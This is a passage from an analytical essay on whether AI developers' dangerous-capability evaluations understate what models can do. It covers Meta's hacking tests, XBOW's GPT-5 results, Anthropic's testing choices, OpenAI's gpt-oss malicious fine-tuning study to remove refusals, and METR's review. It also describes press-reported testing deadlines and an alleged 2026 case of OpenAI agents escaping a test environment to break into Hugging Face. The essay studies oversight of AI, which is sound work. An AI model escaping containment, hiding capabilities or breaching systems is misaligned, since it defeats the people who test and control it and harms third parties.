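Meta's case is less favourable to the developer. Its researchers published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests on which models scored poorly, and concluded that language models in their present state were not likely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Other researchers then raised the score on one test from 5% to 100% by letting the model reason in writing and use tools. This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo result that Barnett and Thiergart describe. If so, Meta had used the weak setup on a competitor's model as well as its own, which makes it less likely that Meta chose the setup to make its own models look less dangerous. Still, the general conclusion that language models are poor hackers suited Meta, because it releases them.

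Meta's response is more troubling than the original mistake. In the next version of the tests, it listed the lack of written reasoning and tools as a limitation, so it knew about the problem, but it kept the same method. Outsiders can't tell whether it did so to get low scores, to keep the results comparable with earlier ones or to save effort. AI Lab Watch claims only that Meta's tests could not rule out that the model was dangerous, not that it was.

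XBOW, a company that sells an automated system for finding security flaws, provides a different type of comparison. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it judged the model to be below its "High" threshold for cyber risk. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 did about as well as o3, an earlier model, on capture-the-flag challenges, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025), published later that month, reports the results of running GPT-5 inside XBOW's system, which had been using a combination of models from Anthropic and Google. With GPT-5, the system's pass rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%, and it broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time.

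XBOW sells the product it was testing, so it had its own conflict of interest, which favoured a high score. It also compared two sets of models on one platform, so the doubling does not measure under-elicitation at OpenAI. Measuring that would require running GPT-5 through OpenAI's tests with XBOW's tools, which XBOW did not report doing.

But XBOW's result is evidence against treating OpenAI's tests as an upper bound on GPT-5's hacking ability. OpenAI found GPT-5 no better at hacking than o3, whereas de Moor and Ziegler had got little out of o3 and found GPT-5 the best model they had ever used. Their platform, which had purpose-built tools, specialised agents and a central coordinator, revealed a difference that OpenAI's setup had not. OpenAI's system card had warned that better scaffolding could raise the scores, and XBOW's result confirmed this within weeks. De Moor and Ziegler noted the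 warning and wrote that they did not dispute OpenAI's assessment.

A weak test can also give high scores while hiding progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, which would have led readers to conclude wrongly that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Both scores were below 59%, so OpenAI's figure was not an understatement, but they showed a difference between the models that OpenAI's result had not. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which describes the case, suggests that OpenAI's version may have been too easy to separate the two models. SecureBio published its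 recommended version only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

None of these cases shows the typical gap between a developer's score and a good outside one. Stein-Perlman calls his own examples cherry-picked and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The same comparison of model reports supports his point about public information. It measured three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. Although these were among the most detailed reports then available, none described the elicitation in full or specified what results would have led the company to a different conclusion. On each report's best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied,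 the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

The omissions may have innocent explanations. The checklist came out after the reports, so developers may not have thought to include some items. Publishing details of elicitation could also help an attacker or a competitor. In such cases, the comparison recommends that a developer give the full details to an independent party, which could then publicly confirm that the elicitation was sound.

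### Whether the gaps point to a motive

Weak elicitation is common even among people who gain nothing from a low danger score. *Frontier Lag* describes a gap in academic papers similar to the one in developers' reports, and attributes it to factors such as slow publication, limited access to models and poor reporting habits. It also cites work by METR in which elicitation affected results on some tasks far more than the model version did. So if an outsider gets twice the developer's score, the developer's haste or lack of skill could fully explain the difference.

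Comparing a company's safety tests with its advertised benchmarks for the same model avoids part of this difficulty, and this comparison is possible for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a forum post on the launch, describes how Anthropic got its best results on two advertised benchmarks, GPQA and AIME. Anthropic had the model write 256 answers to each question and used a scoring model to choose the best. It also published ordinary single-attempt results.

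Anthropic used one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, for both the advertised result and the safety test. The benchmark asks a model to fix bugs reported in real software projects. For the advertised result, Anthropic generated many solutions, threw out those that failed the tests the model could see, and selected the best of the rest. For the safety test, it used the 42 problems that would take an engineer more than an hour. Over 20 separate attempts, the model solved an average of 9.65 of these problems, or 23%, against a threshold of 50%.

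If a problem counted as solved when any of ten attempts succeeded, the model's score would depend on which problems it solved each time. The score would be about 93% if the model had the same 23% chance on every problem, but it would stay at 23% if the model solved the same ten or so problems every time and never solved the others. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and the average alone isn't enough to tell whether it is above or below 50%.

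Anthropic had once planned to count a problem as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. That is a good argument for the ten-try method, and Anthropic's departure from it is the most suspicious detail in the comparison. But Anthropic's threshold for this model was whether it could *reliably* do most tasks that take a junior engineer two to eight hours, and an average success rate is a natural measure of reliability. Stein-Perlman thought the single-attempt method was unreasonable but acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed.

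The rest of the system card is evidence against low effort on safety tests as a complete explanation. In biology, Anthropic picked the best of several answers, used a version of the model without its safeguards where one was available, and revised its prompts after studying the failures. In hacking, it usually gave the model up to 30 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A developer with a conflict of interest would be most tempted to test weakly where a model is close to a threshold, and in biology this model was fairly close. It scored 69.7% on a set of virology tasks for which Anthropic treated anything below 50% as reassuring and anything above 80% as a sign that stronger safeguards were needed. Yet Anthropic appears to have used more generous elicitation in the biology tests than in the software tests, where the model was well below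 the main threshold.

Anthropic ran a benchmark of laboratory skills without giving the model search or bioinformatics tools, which probably lowered the score. This can't have helped Anthropic, because it had already decided that scores on that benchmark were too high to count as evidence of safety. An oversight or lack of time is a likelier explanation than a wish for a low score.

*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) describes how OpenAI advertised GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on a general-knowledge benchmark. GPT-4o had reasoned in writing, but OpenAI showed its score next to rivals' scores obtained without written reasoning. Under the rivals' conditions GPT-4o scored 87.2%, so the choice of method made it look better.

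The other example is OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. OpenAI split the task into five stages and compared people with and without access to the model. Experts with access did better at all five stages, and students with access did better at three. According to Chan, adding the stages together gives a statistically significant benefit for experts. OpenAI instead tested each stage separately and applied a standard correction for multiple tests, which made the significance threshold five times as strict. It then reported no significant effect, so the choice of method made the model look safer.

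The correction is good practice when a study asks five separate questions. Chan objects that the stages were parts of one question, whether the model helps someone complete the whole task, and this seems persuasive. Chan doesn't say whether OpenAI chose the correction before it saw the data, which would settle the question of motive. He also cautions that exaggerated claims by AI companies need not be deliberate. Two choices that both favour the company are weak evidence of bias, because a critic looking for such choices will find them more easily than ones that went against the company.

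Even this sort of comparison needs tests that the models don't already pass. By 2026 Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers, and according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* it based this mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR could compare the survey with its own measurements of Claude models, but an outsider can't rerun a survey with better tools or a larger budget. The respondents also work for the company whose risk assessment relied on their answers.

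## OpenAI's gpt-oss study and its outside review

Most of the tests described so far measured a model as its developer had built it. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before deciding whether to publish the weights. It also published an account of the method and let a few outsiders criticise it beforehand, which makes this the best-documented attempt by a developer to support an upper-bound claim.

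OpenAI had a lot to lose from a finding that gpt-oss could reach the "High" threshold, because the company would probably have had to keep the model unpublished. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company cannot add safeguards to an open model after release or withdraw it. If the model had run only on OpenAI's own servers, the company could have released it with stronger safeguards.

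### How OpenAI played the attacker

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They first rewarded the larger of the two gpt-oss models for complying with dangerous requests, until it almost never refused. They then used reinforcement learning to improve one version in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking, using capture-the-flag challenges. They did not try this for AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's safety framework, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and fine-tuning would add little.

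Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who is technically skilled, can collect specialised data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Their study relies on the argument Redwood Research describes, with OpenAI's staff standing in for the attacker. The staff's skill is hard to question, since few attackers could match the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. But the argument also requires the staff to try as hard as the attacker would. Wallace and colleagues give the attacker's budget but do not state what OpenAI spent or how long it trained, so readers can't compare OpenAI's effort with the attacker's. For hacking, they used the model's score on a separate set of challenges to decide when to stop, so training should have ended when it no longer helped, although a different kind of training might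 still have helped.

OpenAI compared the results with o3, which it had already judged below "High" in biology and hacking. If that judgment was right and the fine-tuned model is weaker than o3, it should be below "High" too. In biology, the researchers also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) to see whether gpt-oss would give attackers something they didn't already have.

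### Biology and hacking results

The training raised many biology scores substantially. On questions about planning a biological attack, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser. Much of the gain therefore came from ability the model already had, as with the password-locked models described earlier. The fine-tuned version still fell short of the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite extra training for that task.

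In OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. The two models scored about the same on four automated tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio. The study's abstract simply describes gpt-oss as weaker than o3, which makes the gap in biology look clearer than it was. The description is still a reasonable summary of OpenAI's tests, and SecureBio's wider assessment also found gpt-oss less reliable.

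Fine-tuning barely improved the hacking scores. The gain on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges was small enough to be chance, and in the model card the fine-tuned model scores three points below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The researchers also trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions and had it pick the best of several possible next steps. They report that none of their extra methods added more than four percentage points.

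They also estimated how far repeated attempts could raise the score, using

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where P(k) is the chance of at least one success in k attempts and p is the chance on a single attempt. With α = 1 this is the formula for independent attempts used earlier. A smaller α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If α were 0.5, for example, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones. From their data, Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-resourced group could afford this when searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but that so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. The bound is therefore weaker for the first kind of attacker.

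Wallace and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the small gain. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not help, and it left the browser unused 74% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or stopping too soon. The model had already been trained extensively in this kind of work, so the researchers were not surprised that a little more training made no difference.

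But better scaffolding is meant to fix these failures. The researchers acknowledge that their scaffolding was basic, and that earlier work had got better results from systems that keep track of an agent's progress and delegate parts of the task. XBOW's results with GPT-5, published the same month, suggest that a purpose-built platform can make a large difference. The study is good evidence that more training of the kind OpenAI tried adds little to gpt-oss's hacking ability, but weaker evidence that better tools wouldn't help an attacker.

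Wallace and colleagues also describe their training data as small and incomplete. For instance, it included many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They add that an attacker might gain by training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They have some evidence against a quick gain from this. OpenAI had trained o4-mini without the same reduction in biology data, and o4-mini did no better than gpt-oss in biology once both had stopped refusing.

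In the model card, OpenAI refers to "maximum elicitation conditions" in biology but calls the hacking scores likely "lower bounds" that better elicitation could raise substantially. The biology scores are likely lower bounds too, because small data sets and simple tools limited both halves of the study.

OpenAI's separate claim, that gpt-oss would add little to the biological dangers of existing open models, has stronger support in one respect. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, which should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, yet at least one rival came close on most tests. However, the result depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat by three to five points in SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the study, and OpenAI found in follow-up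 tests that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

Competition can thus make a release easier to justify, since each rival's model reduces the harm that the next one adds. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could push capabilities past "High" without any single release looking like a large step, and they recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

### What METR could ask for

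OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method rather than repeat the experiment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company did so because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run such training. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial of the method on o4-mini, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. OpenAI then ran its experiments on gpt-oss, taking their recommendations into account.

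OpenAI limited what the reviewers could recommend. Besides being relevant to catastrophic risk, a proposal had to be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and labelled six of them high-urgency. It reports that OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, although the categories in METR's own table add up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | High-urgency: implemented / made | All: implemented / made |
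|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 / 4 | 5 / 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 / 1 | 2 / 6 |
| Safeguards | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Other information | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 |

The model card combines the three reviewers' recommendations, which OpenAI counts as 22. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high-urgency. It publishes its reasons for rejecting the other three high-urgency recommendations, but not for the eight others it didn't act on.

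The review improved the tests. METR concentrated on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. ProtocolQA scores therefore looked likely to decide whether OpenAI would classify a model as "High". After the review, OpenAI gave gpt-oss more training on such errors and added a similar test based on unpublished procedures, so the model could not have found the answers online.

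OpenAI also fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance, and reran all the models. METR, which had no product to launch, had asked for further checks on the test, and the correction applied to o3 as well as gpt-oss. Both facts make it less likely that OpenAI lowered scores on the decisive test because it wanted a low result.

OpenAI acted on all four high-urgency recommendations about elicitation, but only one, training on data more like ProtocolQA, strengthened the elicitation directly. The other three were to show how scores changed with more computing at test time, describe the assumed attacker more clearly, and separate refusals from lack of ability. These changes help readers judge the result but do little to raise the model's score.

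OpenAI did not carry out four of the six evaluations that METR proposed. METR had not considered those four high-urgency, which suggests that omitting them was not a serious problem. But the 14-day rule had already prevented reviewers from recommending anything that would take longer, even if they thought the model needed another three months of work. Three working weeks is probably too little time to commission a large set of expert training examples or to build a hacking platform like XBOW's, and these would have addressed the weaknesses that Wallace and colleagues admit.

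One of the high-urgency proposals that OpenAI rejected was to choose the best of several answers in all the tests. OpenAI expected little additional gain from rerunning everything, and it had some grounds for this, since similar methods had added little where it had tried them. But this expectation is the estimate p in the stopping rule discussed earlier, and OpenAI was estimating it when a delay would have hurt OpenAI itself.

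None of this shows that OpenAI chose the limit to get a low score. It set the limit before it ran the final experiments on gpt-oss, and ordinary release pressure would explain it equally well. But the limit matters more to the upper-bound claim than the improvements do. The reviewers could help OpenAI use the available time better, but they could not find out whether a few more months would have changed the answer. Other researchers had no chance to comment before the launch, because OpenAI published the study on 5 August 2025, the same day as the model card.

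METR also notes a case that OpenAI's assumed attacker does not cover. A biology start-up with more money than that attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which someone with much less skill could then misuse. OpenAI did not ask its reviewers to consider this case, although its "High" threshold in biology concerns help for people with little training.

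### The unpublished thresholds

In its remaining high-urgency request, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it makes these decisions through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registration means recording, before a test, what conclusion each result will lead to, so that nobody can change the standard after seeing the score. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had chosen and registered them, so outsiders cannot check whether the standard stayed the same.

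The choice of threshold could easily have affected the verdict. On one multiple-choice biology test, every model OpenAI examined would have exceeded a threshold of 63%, the 80th percentile among PhD experts, but none would have exceeded a threshold of 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

The model card gives an indicative threshold of 36.4% for the new test of laboratory errors, and all the models scored below it. But it does not explain how OpenAI combines the tests. If a model has to pass every test, failing the two tests of laboratory errors is enough to keep gpt-oss below "High". If passing most of them is enough, o3 itself might qualify, and the comparison with o3 would no longer be reassuring. One reviewer had suggested removing ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing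 that it measured something the other tests did not. That argument is reasonable, but the decision also kept a test that OpenAI's models were failing.

METR proposes that developers publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. Where new tests make this difficult, it suggests showing any revised thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before using them. OpenAI could have shown METR any revised thresholds for gpt-oss, since METR was already working under a non-disclosure agreement.

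That agreement also gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post, a condition that appears in contract terms OpenAI published later. OpenAI required one material change, the removal of a reference to differences between the early draft of the study and the published version, because it considers drafts confidential. METR had included the reference when discussing the request for clear criteria, and says its conclusions did not change. In the approved post, METR still criticises OpenAI's secrecy about thresholds and discloses the edit, so OpenAI did not use its approval to suppress all criticism. But the edit removed information about the point METR considered unresolved, and readers cannot judge how important that information was.

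### Later tests of gpt-oss

Outsiders could test OpenAI's claim directly by fine-tuning gpt-oss with at least as large a budget and better tools, then checking whether it scored higher. Anyone can download the model, but a full comparison is difficult because OpenAI has not released some of its biology questions. Even if the model did score higher, outsiders could not show that it had reached "High" without knowing the threshold.

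The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published scores for gpt-oss on two hacking benchmarks in a December 2025 evaluation of another model. On Cybench, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the tasks, compared with 35.5% for DeepSeek R1-0528 and 73.5% for GPT-5. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web applications, gpt-oss scored 42.2%, R1-0528 36.0% and GPT-5 65.6%. CAISI does not mention any fine-tuning of gpt-oss, so these results do not test the upper-bound claim.

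CAISI's figures fill a gap in OpenAI's study, which compared gpt-oss with other open models only in biology. By those figures, gpt-oss was noticeably better at hacking than R1-0528, the open model that OpenAI had at first treated as gpt-oss's main rival. The release may therefore have added more to what attackers could do with open models in hacking than in biology. CAISI's table leaves out Qwen 3 Thinking and the original Kimi K2, which might have come closer to gpt-oss.

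Fine-tuning can improve other models' hacking by more than OpenAI managed. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that one fine-tuned model gained an average of 11.4 percentage points across three sets of capture-the-flag challenges. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because a model with less previous training in using tools has more to gain. The two gains are also not directly comparable, because *Cyber-Zero* counts single attempts, whereas OpenAI measured whether any of 12 attempts succeeded.

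More recently, *Introducing dfs-large1* (2026) describes how the security company depthfirst did further reinforcement learning on GLM 5.2, another open model, inside its own security platform. The company reports that performance was still improving, with no clear sign of levelling off. Because depthfirst is selling the product and started from a different model a year later, its result provides little evidence about gpt-oss itself. But it does weaken OpenAI's case for reviewing the method instead of repeating the experiment, because by then a smaller company could run this kind of training itself, with a partner supplying the training infrastructure.

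These results don't show whether anyone has got more dangerous capability from gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Many people have had the opportunity. According to CAISI, gpt-oss had been downloaded more than 20 times as often as Kimi K2 Thinking a month after each model's release. Anyone who made gpt-oss more dangerous for criminal purposes would have good reason not to publish the scores.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) later applied the study's findings to two new open models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. This was a sensible shortcut in October 2025, because OpenAI had added no biology or hacking data and only three months had passed since the study. Relying on the same findings becomes less safe as fine-tuning and scaffolding methods improve.

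The study's wording has also become more confident. In August 2025, the abstract said that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* instead concludes that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". That is a claim about harm outside the tests. The original study cautioned that its comparisons were noisy and that benchmark scores might miss other differences between models, such as how easy they are to fine-tune.

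The general method has support, although this bound remains uncertain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before developers release open weights. It also says they should consider other changes that users can make, such as merging the model with another. OpenAI's study concentrated on reinforcement learning and did not test merging, so a later study could start there.

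## Testimony and documents on launch schedules and competition

Unusually, OpenAI disclosed its limit of 14 business days on what the gpt-oss reviewers could propose. Developers rarely disclose how long they spend testing a model, so most of what outsiders know comes from staff and testers who spoke to journalists. Many were anonymous, and unhappy staff are more likely to talk to reporters, so it matters who spoke and what they were in a position to know. Company policies add some evidence about how developers respond to rivals.

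### OpenAI's testing times from GPT-4 to o3

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Testers reportedly found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, so a test lasting a few weeks would have missed them. The methods were new, though, and a team that knew what to look for might have found these capabilities sooner.

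OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week in the spring of 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that some of the company's safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date. Its sources were three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Company leaders had chosen the launch date, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

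A representative of the team responsible for the tests, also anonymous, partly confirmed this. He said a week had been enough to complete them but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. He knew the tests first-hand and had no obvious reason to make his own team look rushed, so his admission is better evidence than the complaints. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

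The representative also described preparations that made the short window less damaging. His team began practice runs a few weeks before the launch date and had human evaluators ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he and the company's leaders agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback weakened the conflict of interest, because an alarming result would not have delayed the launch. It did not give anyone more time, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have to analyse the results quickly.

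These complaints are about testing in general, and nobody quoted in the article mentions fine-tuning. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. The case is therefore good evidence of release pressure, but not of anyone stopping a test because they liked the score.

Two former employees quoted in the same article described OpenAI's priorities more broadly. William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, but he had resigned in February, before the GPT-4o tests. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

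In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, and fewer resources than before. The report cited eight people familiar with the process, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder adds that testers had days to evaluate o3, and that sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that one current tester called the approach "reckless", and that some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. All three summaries rest on the Financial Times report, so they do not corroborate one another.

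A current tester knows how long they had with a model but may not know what other teams did. For example, an outside group might get a model for three days after OpenAI's staff had spent weeks on earlier versions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do and that "they're all in a rush", but he did not witness the o3 tests. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, and pointed to its automated tools and its testing of near-final models.

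Comparing six months with a few days also somewhat exaggerates the change. By 2025 OpenAI was improving its models more often, sometimes without major training runs, as it explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model that differs only slightly from one OpenAI has already tested needs fewer new tests. But if every model in a series gets only a brief test because it is close to the last one, none gets a long test, even though the small changes may add up to a large one.

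### Outside testers in 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, suggests that the problem had spread beyond one company. Some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and that connection limited how much they could use it.

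Such a limit can matter as much as the number of days allowed for testing. The UK researchers who measured the effect of letting models use more tokens found that scores on a set of 71 hacking challenges were still rising at 50 million tokens. Five runs at each challenge, with up to 50 million tokens per run, would use up to 17.75 billion tokens. If the connection allowed a million tokens a minute (an invented figure), the runs could take more than 12 days of continuous use, or about five weeks if three teams shared it equally. Such a connection also usually lets testers send prompts to a model but not train it, so they may be unable to fine-tune it however long they have.

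Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give outside testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. Chan knew something about such arrangements from working at METR, and after leaving he could speak more freely than someone whose next test depended on a company's goodwill. However, Axios gives no example of a company cutting off a critical tester. Outside testers also cannot see how long a developer's own staff spend testing a model.

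More time would not solve every problem that Axios describes. Chris Canal, the head of the testing company EquiStamp, said that a client wanted a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million to build. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before its public release. Some evaluators therefore favour testing during training, which would also give outsiders more time to test.

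### California's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him calling the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure OpenAI itself gave to Bonta's office. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing.

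These are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when the state filed its suit. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta had been investigating for months and may know things the public does not. But his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, and he is also trying to win a case.

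The suit mainly accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models too freely, in an environment that could not contain them, which is almost the opposite of under-elicitation. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta's office alleges that the company kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that its security was inadequate. If this is true, OpenAI put speed ahead of care, but its scores were not necessarily too low. A secure environment takes time to build, so a developer in a hurry may have to choose between a weak test and an unsafe one.

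The case could still produce better evidence about weak testing than any of the press reports. If it goes far enough, the state may obtain internal schedules and messages that would help show whether a test ended because of a launch date or its result. The Florida Attorney General had already accused OpenAI of putting speed to market before safety, but that suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users.

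### Why a short window harms fine-tuning most

A developer short of time can often finish a set of automated questions sooner by using more computers. Evaluation fine-tuning is harder to speed up because each step depends on the one before. The team has to collect or commission examples, train the model on them and test the result. Then it has to work out why the model still fails and change the data or the training method before trying again.

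In an invented example, a team spends ten days collecting data, three on a training run and one on testing, then three studying the failures and revising the data before the next run. The first result arrives on day 14, and each further result takes another seven days. The team gets no results in one week, one in two weeks and five in six weeks. Twice as many computers might cut the training run to a day and a half, but the first result would still take 12.5 days.

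A team with two weeks thus has to rely on its first attempt, the one most likely to contain mistakes. It could train several versions at once, but it could not use the results of one round to design the next.

Preparation helps a good deal. A team that already has data from testing an earlier model gets its first result on day four and its second on day 11. The experiments with password-locked models suggest that a few good examples can sometimes bring out an ability the model already has. But in biology, scarce experts may have to write the examples, and a team may not know which examples it needs until it sees the new model fail.

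Anthropic has described a similar conflict between frequent and thorough testing. Its early policy required a comprehensive assessment at least every three months. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that schedule "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". In October 2024 the company changed the requirement to an assessment after six months of improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods), whichever came first.

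In the same revision, Anthropic dropped specific testing rules, including one on using 1% of compute for elicitation, because it had found that such rules may become outdated. Instead, it required testers to match the effort it expected from attackers. This better supports an upper-bound claim, since 1% might be far more or far less than an attacker would use. But a team with a deadline can more easily persuade itself that it has matched an imagined attacker than that it has used a fixed amount of compute. In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk but sets no minimum testing time or elicitation budget.

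### Automated tests and earlier checkpoints

OpenAI's defence of shorter testing has some merit. Its 2025 framework describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and slower expert studies that check whether those tests measure the right things. If a model fails tests that are much easier than causing real harm, and the testers have made a reasonable attempt to elicit its capabilities, a few days of testing may be enough to show that it is far from a threshold.

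Automated tests become less useful for showing that risks are low once models pass them. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risks were low, although passing did not prove that they were high. The company also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer in this position has to delay the release, rely on evidence about an older model, or do without the slower test.

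Testing earlier checkpoints can recover much of the lost time. OpenAI tried out its malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini before applying it to gpt-oss. A developer could do the same with a near-final version of the model it intends to release, collecting the data and correcting its mistakes while training continued. Once the final model was ready, it would only have to repeat the best training run and the test, which takes four days in the invented example. Testers who reportedly had "just days" with the final model could therefore still have tested it thoroughly.

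But that depends on the developer repeating the fine-tuning on the final version. Late training may add abilities that the near-final version lacked, and two versions with similar scores before fine-tuning may have different scores after it. In the reply reported by City AM, OpenAI did not make clear whether it fine-tuned the earlier versions or repeated any of that work on the final one. A developer could settle this without revealing anything dangerous by publishing the date of each fine-tuning run and the checkpoint used. Outside testers would also need early access, or only the developer's own staff would benefit from the longer window.

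### Policies that mention competitors

The race models discussed earlier predict that competition will lead companies to cut back on safety. Two developers have included provisions on competition in their safety frameworks, although these provisions mainly cover safeguards and pauses rather than the length of tests.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is presumably that OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm when people can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's.

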